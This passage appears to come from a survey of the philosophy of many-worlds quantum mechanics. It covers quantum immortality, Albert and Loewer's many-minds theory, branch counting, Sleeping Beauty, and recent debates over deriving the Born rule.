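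O'Brien concludes that nothing settles which rule is right unless one accepts extra facts about identity or value, and he turns to psychology. He imagines a civilisation that learns that, according to its best physics, its power stations should have destroyed the world many times in the past twenty years. He expects that people would eventually stop being afraid and come to believe that they will always survive. They might well, but the survivors would feel this way whether or not they were right, because nobody remains in the other branches to disagree, and lucky survivors in a single world would feel the same.

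### Surviving in ever worse condition

David Lewis reached the same conclusion as Peter J. Lewis in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, published in 2004 after David Lewis's death. He reasoned that there is no experience of being dead, so the cat should not expect one and should divide its expectations among the branches in which it lives. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces this opinion to a story he read around 1960, about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but copied its customers and killed the originals. He thought that if the killing was painless, this "wasn't very nefarious at all". He wrote to Peter J. Lewis in April 2001, "One surviving branch is good enough."

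Suppose that an accident has a 90 per cent chance of killing Alice, a 9 per cent chance of crippling her and a 1 per cent chance of leaving her unhurt. If she ignores the branches in which she dies, she should expect to be crippled with probability 0.09/0.10, or 90 per cent. The same reasoning applies to every later accident and illness, and to old age. Lewis warned that we should expect to become crippled, lonely, mentally infirm and deathly ill without ever dying. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) treats this as a problem of which later individuals count as the same person, and draws on Robert Nozick's theory that a person continues as whoever most closely continues them.

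Lewis regarded the prospect as a reason to hope, rather than to believe, that no-collapse theories are false. Papineau thought it would count as evidence against them, because our fear of death presumably evolved to serve our ancestors' interests, and a theory on which they would have done much better without it is suspect. But natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants in branches with most of the Born weight, and that would produce a fear of death whatever an individual ought to expect.

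In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), Papineau defended the Everettian account of probability against the rest of Lewis's lecture. According to O'Brien, he also complained that Lewis gives no reason for changing the usual rule about Born weights in cases of death.

### When a mind's brain dies

Neither Lewis was discussing a theory in which minds move by chance. In Albert and Loewer's theory, what Alice should expect depends on the law that governs her minds. After an hour in the box, her brain is in the state

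√0.5 |alive and believes she is safe⟩ + √0.5 |dead⟩.

The transition rule gives each mind a 0.5 chance of moving to the belief that she is safe. A dead brain has no beliefs, so the rule does not cover the remaining 0.5. Hemmo and Pitowsky state the rule for a measurement "involving a conscious observer", so their version does not cover this case either. Albert and Loewer did not say in 1989 what happens to a mind when a component contains a dead brain, and no one seems to have published an answer. What follows is therefore an inference from Albert and Loewer's postulates.

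One way to fill the gap is to let minds end. Each mind then has a 0.5 chance of surviving, and half of Alice's minds cease to exist (or go on without any experiences, which is the same for her). The box is as dangerous as in a single world, so with the values above, getting in is worth −500. O'Brien's complaint that Papineau has no objective probabilities does not apply here, since each mind has its own chance of one half.

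The other way is to renormalise, so that the 0.5 becomes 1 and all of Alice's minds move to the living brain. Getting in is then worth 0 and refusing is worth −6, so she should get in, as Peter J. Lewis says. If she does, Bob, waiting outside, has an even chance of finding her dead whether or not the measure is renormalised.

Everett seems to have believed something similar. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's "Many-Worlds" Multiverse* (2023) quotes a biography by Eugene Shikhovtsev, according to which Everett thought that at each branching his consciousness would follow a path that did not lead to death.

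Renormalising causes trouble when death is delayed, though it seems harmless when death is instantaneous. Suppose Alice sees, before any poison is released, whether the atom has decayed, and that the poison, if released, has a 999 in 1,000 chance of killing her. Half of her minds see that the atom has decayed. Their branch then evolves into one component in which her brain is dead and another, with a thousandth of the branch's weight, in which she recovers.

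If minds can end, one in a thousand of these minds survives. That is 0.0005 of the minds Alice started with, which equals the Born weight of the branch in which she recovers. If the chances are renormalised, all of these minds survive, so half of Alice's minds are in a branch with a weight of 0.0005 and the other half are in a branch with a weight of 0.5. This contradicts the postulate that the share of minds in each branch equals its Born weight, even if we compare only the branches in which she is alive.

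Albert and Loewer introduced a continuum of minds so that the brain would fix these shares. Renormalising would give up that advantage, so letting minds end fits their theory better. This requires a small clarification that, after a death, the shares are fractions of all the minds Alice had before it. If they were fractions of only the surviving minds, they would have to add up to 1, although the living branches have a total weight of about one half.

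Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, also uses a delay to argue against quantum immortality. If dying took several minutes, everyone would agree that the experiment was a bad idea. Making death instantaneous changes nothing for the survivors, so it cannot make the experiment a good one. Mallah describes what is lost as an amount of consciousness, which he takes to be proportional to Born weight. The experiment halves this amount. A survivor is certain to be in a living branch, but only because nobody is left in the others, and the living branch contains no more consciousness than before.

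Mallah adds that a believer in quantum immortality must make two assumptions: that a consciousness follows one branch at random, and that this branch is selected only from those in which the consciousness continues. He rejects both. Albert and Loewer postulate the first, but their theory would yield the second only if the probabilities were renormalised over the surviving branches.

### Ten hours in the box

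Suppose Alice spends ten separate hours in the box, with an even chance of death each time, and survives. The probability of this is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) separates two claims that Tegmark made about such cases: that an experiment can distinguish many worlds from other interpretations, and that the experimenter should take her own survival as evidence for many worlds.

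Whether a survivor should become more confident that every result occurs depends on how she describes her evidence. Suppose she began with a 1 per cent degree of belief that every result occurs. The evidence that someone survived has a probability of 1 if every result occurs and 1/1,024 if only one does, so it raises her odds from 1:99 to 1,024:99 and her degree of belief to about 91 per cent. If minds can end, the evidence that this particular mind survived has a probability of 1/1,024 in both cases, so her degree of belief stays at 1 per cent.

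O'Brien attributes the second description to Papineau's 2004 paper and compares it with a dispute about fine-tuning. Life seems possible only if the constants of physics lie close to their actual values. Some philosophers explain why the constants suit life by supposing that there are very many universes with different constants, a few of which were bound to suit life. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that our evidence is that this universe suits life, and that the existence of others does not make this more likely. O'Brien argues that White's objection and Papineau's either both succeed or both fail, so anyone who dismisses Alice's survival as evidence must also give up explaining fine-tuning by many universes, which several Everettians would be reluctant to do.

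He adds that Papineau's description requires a strong notion of personal identity. Many Everettians hold that there are no facts about identity beyond physical and psychological continuity. On that view, the word "I" can refer only to the survivor after ten hours, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology that teaches Alice nothing. She does learn something when she finds that she saw "up" in an ordinary measurement, because another Alice saw "down". "I survived" could be news only if someone existed before the experiment who might have turned out not to be the survivor. O'Brien thinks that only David Lewis's theory of persons provides this. On that theory, several exactly similar people exist before a measurement and end up in different branches after it. This requires facts about who is who that no observation could reveal. Physicists and philosophers such as Sean Carroll and David Wallace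 would not accept such facts, because they want little in their theory beyond the quantum state.

In 1988, Albert and Loewer gave minds an identity through time that has no physical basis. Each of Alice's minds exists before the first hour and can refer to itself both then and after the tenth. If minds can end, 1,023 out of every 1,024 do, and a mind that remains has learned that it survived, which might have been false. It was lucky compared with the others, like one of the few survivors of a shipwreck. Its survival is no evidence that every result occurs, because it would have needed the same luck if there were only one world.

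Albert and Loewer can probably avoid giving up the fine-tuning argument as well. Alice's minds existed before the experiment and were at risk in it, whereas nobody existed before the constants of physics took their values. O'Brien dismisses this difference because it relies on persisting identity, but Albert and Loewer's theory already includes persisting identity. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues from the fact that life exists at all, which would be surprising if there were only one history and life-bearing histories were very rare. No earlier mind had to survive for life to begin, so one can accept Baxter's argument and still deny that Alice's ten escapes support many worlds.

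Mallah reaches the same conclusion about survival without assuming that minds persist. If 200 out of 10 billion people spend one hour in the box, about 100 survive, and the probability of being one of them is about 100 in 10 billion, whether there is one world or many. He makes an exception for the only observer ever to have existed, if that observer lives for a long time after many rounds, because in a single world there would probably have been nobody left. If minds persist, this exception disappears, because a lone observer's mind would have had the same chance of surviving with one world or many.

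If the chances are renormalised, this mind was certain to survive ten rounds, and Alice's degree of belief should rise to 91 per cent after all. But this compares a single world with a version of the many-minds view that adds a law about death, and her survival would support that law. Without it, the belief that every result occurs would not be enough to justify the increase.

### The age of an immortal mind

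Mallah also uses age to argue against quantum immortality. If people lived forever, nearly all of their experiences would come at ages far beyond a normal lifespan. Someone who lived to 8,000 would spend only 1 per cent of their life under the age of 80, and for someone who lived forever the proportion would be zero. We find ourselves at ordinary ages, so Mallah concludes that we are not immortal. Tegmark had made a similar point, writing that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet".

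A few extremely old survivors are compatible with Mallah's argument, as long as their weight falls fast enough. Suppose that everyone lives to 80 and that the total weight of the branches in which a person is still alive then halves every ten years. The years after 80 are equivalent to about 14 years at full weight, or 15 per cent of all experience, so nobody should be surprised to be younger than 80. Alice's minds would be distributed this way if minds can end. The argument counts against only the version of the theory in which minds never end.

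Tegmark argued that consciousness usually fades gradually as people die, so old age lacks the abrupt switch between life and death that the thought experiment requires. Mallah answered that a person fading in one branch does not affect the fully conscious people in others. If their total weight did not decline, a typical observer would still be extremely old.

A better reply is to question whether anyone should treat the present moment as a random sample from a whole life. Turchin, in *Forever and Again*, regards Mallah's argument as a version of the Doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position among all the people who will ever live. He argues that someone who knows it is Tuesday cannot be a random choice from everyone who exists on Monday or Tuesday, however many more exist on Monday. Only observers with the same "time-stamp" should count, and for a person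 who wonders what will happen next, those are the observers at that person's own next moment.

This reply suits Albert and Loewer's minds particularly well. An immortal mind would be 40 years old at some point, and would have no reason to be surprised by its age then. The transition rule assigns probabilities to the mind's next state given its present one, but not to its being at one stage of its life rather than another. Mallah recognised that his method would mislead immortal people during their first century, but he thought this acceptable because it would be right for almost all of their experiences. That is little help to a 40-year-old, because people need the argument only in their first century, before their age itself can show that they have outlived a normal human lifespan.

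The absence of 300-year-olds among our acquaintances is not evidence against renormalising for minds that persist, either. Even if none of their minds ever ends, other people die at the usual rate in branches that carry nearly all the Born weight. The abnormal-age argument therefore does not rule out renormalising. The mismatch between shares of minds and Born weights is a stronger reason to reject it.

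## Counting branches and locating oneself among them, 2007 to 2026

Albert and Loewer postulate that Born weights give each mind's chances. Someone who believes in branches but not in lasting minds might instead try branch counting, which conflicts badly with the Born rule. This method treats all branches as equally real and takes Alice's probability of seeing "up" to be the number of branches in which she sees it divided by the total.

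### Ten measurements

Suppose Alice measures ten electrons in turn, each with weight 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of results. Assume for now that each sequence has exactly one branch. The weight of a branch is the product of the weights of its ten results, so the branch with ten ups has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and the branch with ten downs has a weight of 0.1¹⁰, one ten-billionth.

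| Number of "ups" | Sequences | Share of all sequences | Total Born weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 386 | 37.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 to 7 | 582 | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 56 | 5.5% | 93.0% |

By the Born rule, Alice should expect about nine ups. If she counts branches, she should expect about five, as with a fair coin, whatever the weights are. A longer series makes the conflict worse. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, points out that as the series grows, sequences with between 85 and 95 per cent "ups" become a vanishing fraction of all sequences, while their total weight approaches 1. Hemmo and Pitowsky comment that if branches are all we have, the success of quantum mechanics looks like a miracle, because most branches contain the wrong frequencies.

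On their account, Albert and Loewer avoid this because each mind takes a random walk through the tree of results, going to "up" with a chance of 0.9 at every fork. Each mind therefore has a 93 per cent chance of ending in one of the 56 branches with eight or more ups, however few those branches are. Only about 0.16 per cent of Alice's minds see five ups or fewer, and their records give them good reason to doubt quantum mechanics.

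The walk also gives the same answer if the tree has more forks than Alice knows about. If an air molecule bounces off the device and divides an "up" branch into a thousand pieces, the chances of reaching the pieces still add up to 0.9, whereas counting branches would give a very different answer.

### How many branches there are

Such extra forks are everywhere, so the assumption of one branch per sequence was false. Saunders, in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2021), explains that any realistic measurement produces huge numbers of branches for each result, which differ in details unrelated to the result. The number depends on the apparatus and its surroundings. Suppose that "up" leads to two million branches and "down" to one million. Counting then gives "up" a probability of two thirds, whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.0001. The probability drops to zero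 only if the weight is exactly zero, which would require perfect alignment between the device that prepares the electron and the device that measures it. In practice, the count does not depend on the electron's state.

There is also no exact number of branches to count. Branches are components of the quantum state that have almost stopped interfering with one another, and no precise threshold defines "almost". The philosopher David Wallace, a leading defender of Everett's interpretation, concludes that the question of how many branches there are makes no sense.

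Saunders thinks a better way of counting can fix both problems. He borrows it from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in the 1870s counted the possible states of a gas by dividing a continuous space of states into cells of equal volume. Saunders divides the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude. If each has a weight of 0.001, Alice's first measurement yields 900 "up" branches and 100 "down" branches. If each has a weight of 0.0001, it yields 9,000 and 1,000. The choice of weight is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the nine-to-one ratio, which changes smoothly with the electron's state.

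This count agrees with the Born rule because its units have equal Born weight. Saunders rejects the charge that the method is contrived. He argues that Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac counted quantum states the same way, and that any sensible count must vary continuously with the state. These arguments make the method respectable, but someone who doubts that weight has anything to do with probability will also doubt that branches of equal weight are the right things to count.

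### Sleeping Beauty

Counting branches might still be a sensible rule for belief. Suppose Alice makes a measurement with her eyes shut. Each of her successors may know the whole quantum state and still not know which successor she is. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about where, when or who one is, in a world whose contents one may know completely.

The standard puzzle about such beliefs is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought into the literature in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? One answer is one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. The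 other is one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Most philosophers who have written on the puzzle prefer one third.

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter J. Lewis argues that believers in many worlds cannot accept the answer that Beauty should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes. He first removes the coin, so that Beauty is certain to wake on both days. Her Monday self and her Tuesday self both continue her Sunday self, but neither remembers being the other. The two successors of someone who measures a spin are related in the same way. If the two results have equal weight, an Everettian has to say before the measurement that each has a probability of one half, although both will occur. Lewis sees no reason to treat Beauty differently, so he concludes that on Sunday she should give waking on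 Monday and waking on Tuesday a probability of one half each, as if only one would happen.

He then puts the coin back. Tails now works like a second toss that picks one of the two days, so Beauty expects to wake only once however the coin lands. She learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so the answer must be one half.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian*, reject the comparison. Beauty's two wakings happen one after the other on the same branch, whereas the two results of a spin measurement lie on different branches. Everettians need probabilities below 1 only where reality branches, so they can say that both wakings are certain and still accept one third. Papineau and Durà-Vilà concede that Vaidman's account might help Lewis, because it bases the probabilities before a measurement on the ignorance of successors who have not yet looked, and Beauty's later selves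 are similarly ignorant. But they would rather give up Vaidman's account than say that Beauty should doubt whether she will wake on Monday.

Their reply blocks Lewis's argument but does not explain why physical branching should reduce a probability below 1 when forgetting does not. Albert and Loewer can explain the difference, because in their theory one mind lives through both of Beauty's wakings, but no mind sees both results of a measurement. They can therefore treat Sleeping Beauty as a puzzle about memory and accept either answer.

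### Khawaja's defence of counting

Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2026) defends counting branches as a rule for self-locating credence. Khawaja uses the rule to challenge the Everett interpretation, arguing that if rational people in a branching world would count branches, they would not expect the frequencies that physicists observe.

Wallace had objected that counting branches is inconsistent over time. Suppose Alice measures one electron, then measures a second only if the first was up. After the first measurement there is one branch for each result, so "up" gets one half. After the second there are three branches, two of which began with "up", so the same result now gets two thirds. Khawaja answers that Alice should count at the moment she looks. If she looks straight after the first measurement, her credence in "up" should be one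 half, and if she keeps her eyes shut until the end, it should be two thirds. Khawaja compares this to the one-third answer in Sleeping Beauty, where credence depends on the observer's situation as well as the coin.

The main argument for the rule is that a credence equal to the fraction of branches with the result has the lowest total inaccuracy across branches. A standard measure of a credence's inaccuracy is its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not. With two "up" branches and one "down" branch, a credence of two thirds in "up" gives a total inaccuracy of 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.67. A credence of 0.9 gives 2 × 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.83.

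This total treats every branch alike. If Alice multiplies each branch's inaccuracy by its weight, the best credence is the Born weight. So the argument depends on whether she should care equally about all her successors, and Khawaja's case for equality is strong. A successor in a low-weight branch has the same kind of brain as any other and feels pain just as intensely. Someone who cares about successors in proportion to their branches' weights would have to accept agony for millions of low-weight successors to benefit a handful of high-weight ones. People in a single world also accept small risks of terrible pain, but in their case the pain will probably never happen. For Albert and Loewer the comparison with ordinary risk is exact, since each of Alice's minds has only a small chance of ending up in the low-weight branches.

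Khawaja also appeals to exchangeability, the principle that credences should not depend on the order of events if their frequencies are the same. Swapping observers between branches does not change how many see each result, so Alice should be equally confident of being in any branch. But a swap can move Alice from a heavy branch to a light one, and the dispute between the two sides is about whether that matters.

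Khawaja replies that vagueness in the number of branches need not make the rule useless, since vagueness does not usually do that to a rule. The chances in statistical mechanics may be vague too, because the low-entropy state in which the universe began has no sharp definition, yet physicists rely on them. Alice could adopt a range of credences, or accept only what holds on every reasonable way of counting the branches. However she counts them, the numbers do not follow the Born weights. Khawaja makes the same complaint about Saunders's method, which groups parts of the state by amplitude when branches are supposed to be the parts that do not interfere. The continuity that Saunders demands is essential to the Schrödinger equation, but Khawaja sees no reason why it should constrain a rule for belief.

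Khawaja's rule also seems to permit signals faster than light, an objection that *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) raises against another repaired counting rule. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of electrons that always give opposite results, with one branch per result. Alice measures hers with her eyes shut. If Bob sees "down", he makes three more measurements with two possible results each, so there are eight branches in which Alice's result is "up" and one in which it is "down". Under the rule, her credence in "up" should be 8/9. If he had instead made the extra measurements after seeing "up", it should be 1/9. If the frequencies she went on to observe matched these credences, Bob could send her messages instantly.

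Khawaja could take this as one more reason to reject Everett. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) had already argued that if the complexity of branching makes measurement results unpredictable, the natural conclusion is that Everett's assumptions are false. Everettians answer that rational people would not count branches. Deutsch and Wallace tried to derive the Born rule from principles of rational choice, such as the principle that nobody should care about extra branching that leaves all their rewards unchanged. Khawaja finds such principles no more compelling than exchangeability. *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms* (Steeger and Read, 2026) reports that Everettians cannot agree on how the derivation should go and that critics consider all the attempts circular.

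### A draw from the jar

In *Against Many Worlds*, the philosophers of physics Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no derivation of the Born rule could work. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43 per cent, but this becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a way that does not depend on colour. In the many-worlds theory all the branches exist and no process draws one of them, so in their view the Born rule does not give the probability of anything. The same reasoning counts against Khawaja's rule, since equal credences also need a process that treats the branches equally.

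Adlam and Barandes consider three ways to get the Born rule and object to each. One could derive it, but no argument leads to a probability unless its premises already contain one. One could infer it from past experiments, but almost every pattern of results continues in some branch and breaks down in another, so past regularity is no guide. One could add it as an axiom, but they object that branches emerge from the quantum state, as tables and chairs emerge from chemistry, and are not basic ingredients of the theory. One therefore cannot assign probabilities to branches by axiom, just as one cannot stipulate by axiom that chairs will be yellow.

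Baxter defends the axiom in a reply dated October 2026. A chair's colour is a physical fact settled by its chemistry, whereas the Born rule changes no physical fact and is only an interpretation of weights that the quantum state already has. Collapse theories also postulate their probabilities. A process that selects one result could follow any law, so selection alone does not explain why the chances are 0.9 and 0.1.

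For Baxter, the probabilities concern the record that a future observer will have. If four players each receive one ace from a fair deal, someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a one in four chance of getting it. Similarly, some successor of Alice is certain to see "up", but no successor sees both results. Baxter assigns a probability of 0.9 to "up" as the record of Alice's successors, and coins the pronoun "we-I" for an observer who has several successors.

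This answers the objection about induction, because the axiom makes a long series with the wrong frequencies very improbable, even though one occurs somewhere. The card game is less helpful because its four players exist before the deal, so each can wonder which ace will be hers, whereas there is only one Alice before the measurement, and she already knows what every successor will see. Baxter acknowledges this difference but denies that probability requires separate players.

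In Albert and Loewer's theory, Alice's minds exist before the measurement, and a random process governed by the Born rule decides which result each will see. The complaint about yellow chairs does not apply, since the minds are basic ingredients of the theory. But Albert and Loewer have to add minds and a law of chance to the physics, and one of the main attractions of Everett's theory was that it added nothing.

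Barrett worked out another addition, his "many-threads" account, in a 2025 chapter. As Baxter reports it, Barrett starts from a dilemma much like the one Loewer had put to Lockwood, in which each result has a probability of either 1 or 0. Threads that never branch avoid this dilemma because every later observer has her own predecessor on her own thread. These predecessors are physically indistinguishable from one another, and each can be uncertain which future is hers.

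A thread has a single future, like one of Albert and Loewer's minds, but Alice is uncertain about which thread she is already on, whereas a mind's future is open until chance decides it. If a thread is a complete history of the world, Alice and Bob on the same thread will always agree about a result, without added correlations between their minds. Threads still need a measure of the probability of being on each one. No random process supplies this measure, so it must be a postulate about self-location.

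### A short future and a long one

Chance and self-locating credence can differ when branches contain different numbers of people. Suppose a quantum event has two possible results. One has a weight of 0.9 and leads to a short human history with 100 billion people in all. The other has a weight of 0.1 and leads to a long history with 10,000 billion. How confident should someone be of living in the long one?

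| Rule | Short history | Long history | Confidence in the long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Weight × population (billions) | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Population (billions) | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

Multiplying weight by population follows the same reasoning as the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty, with people in place of wakings. It suits someone who has no idea when they live. If they then learn that they are among the first 100 billion people, their probability of being in the long history falls from 92 per cent back to 10 per cent, because only 1 per cent of the people in that history are that early. In the Doomsday argument, the same correction for being early is applied to the initial 10 per cent, which reduces it to about 0.1 per cent.

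Alice is alive before the event, so on the many-minds view each of her minds has a 10 per cent chance of entering the long history, and a tenth of them do. The number of people born after her makes no difference, because these chances depend only on her own brain state and how it evolves.

No such answer follows from the theory's postulates for people born after the event. As Hemmo and Pitowsky state them, the postulates give each observer a continuum of minds and specify how those minds divide when a measurement takes place. They do not set the size of Bob's collection of minds relative to Alice's. Someone born only in the long history had no earlier mind that could have gone into the short one. If Albert and Loewer gave that person's minds a total size of 1, like everyone else's, a mind picked at random from all the minds that ever exist would have a 99 per cent chance of belonging to the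 long history. If they made the total 0.1, the weight of the long history, the figure would be 92 per cent. The choice does not change any mind's chances, so no measurement could decide between the two options.
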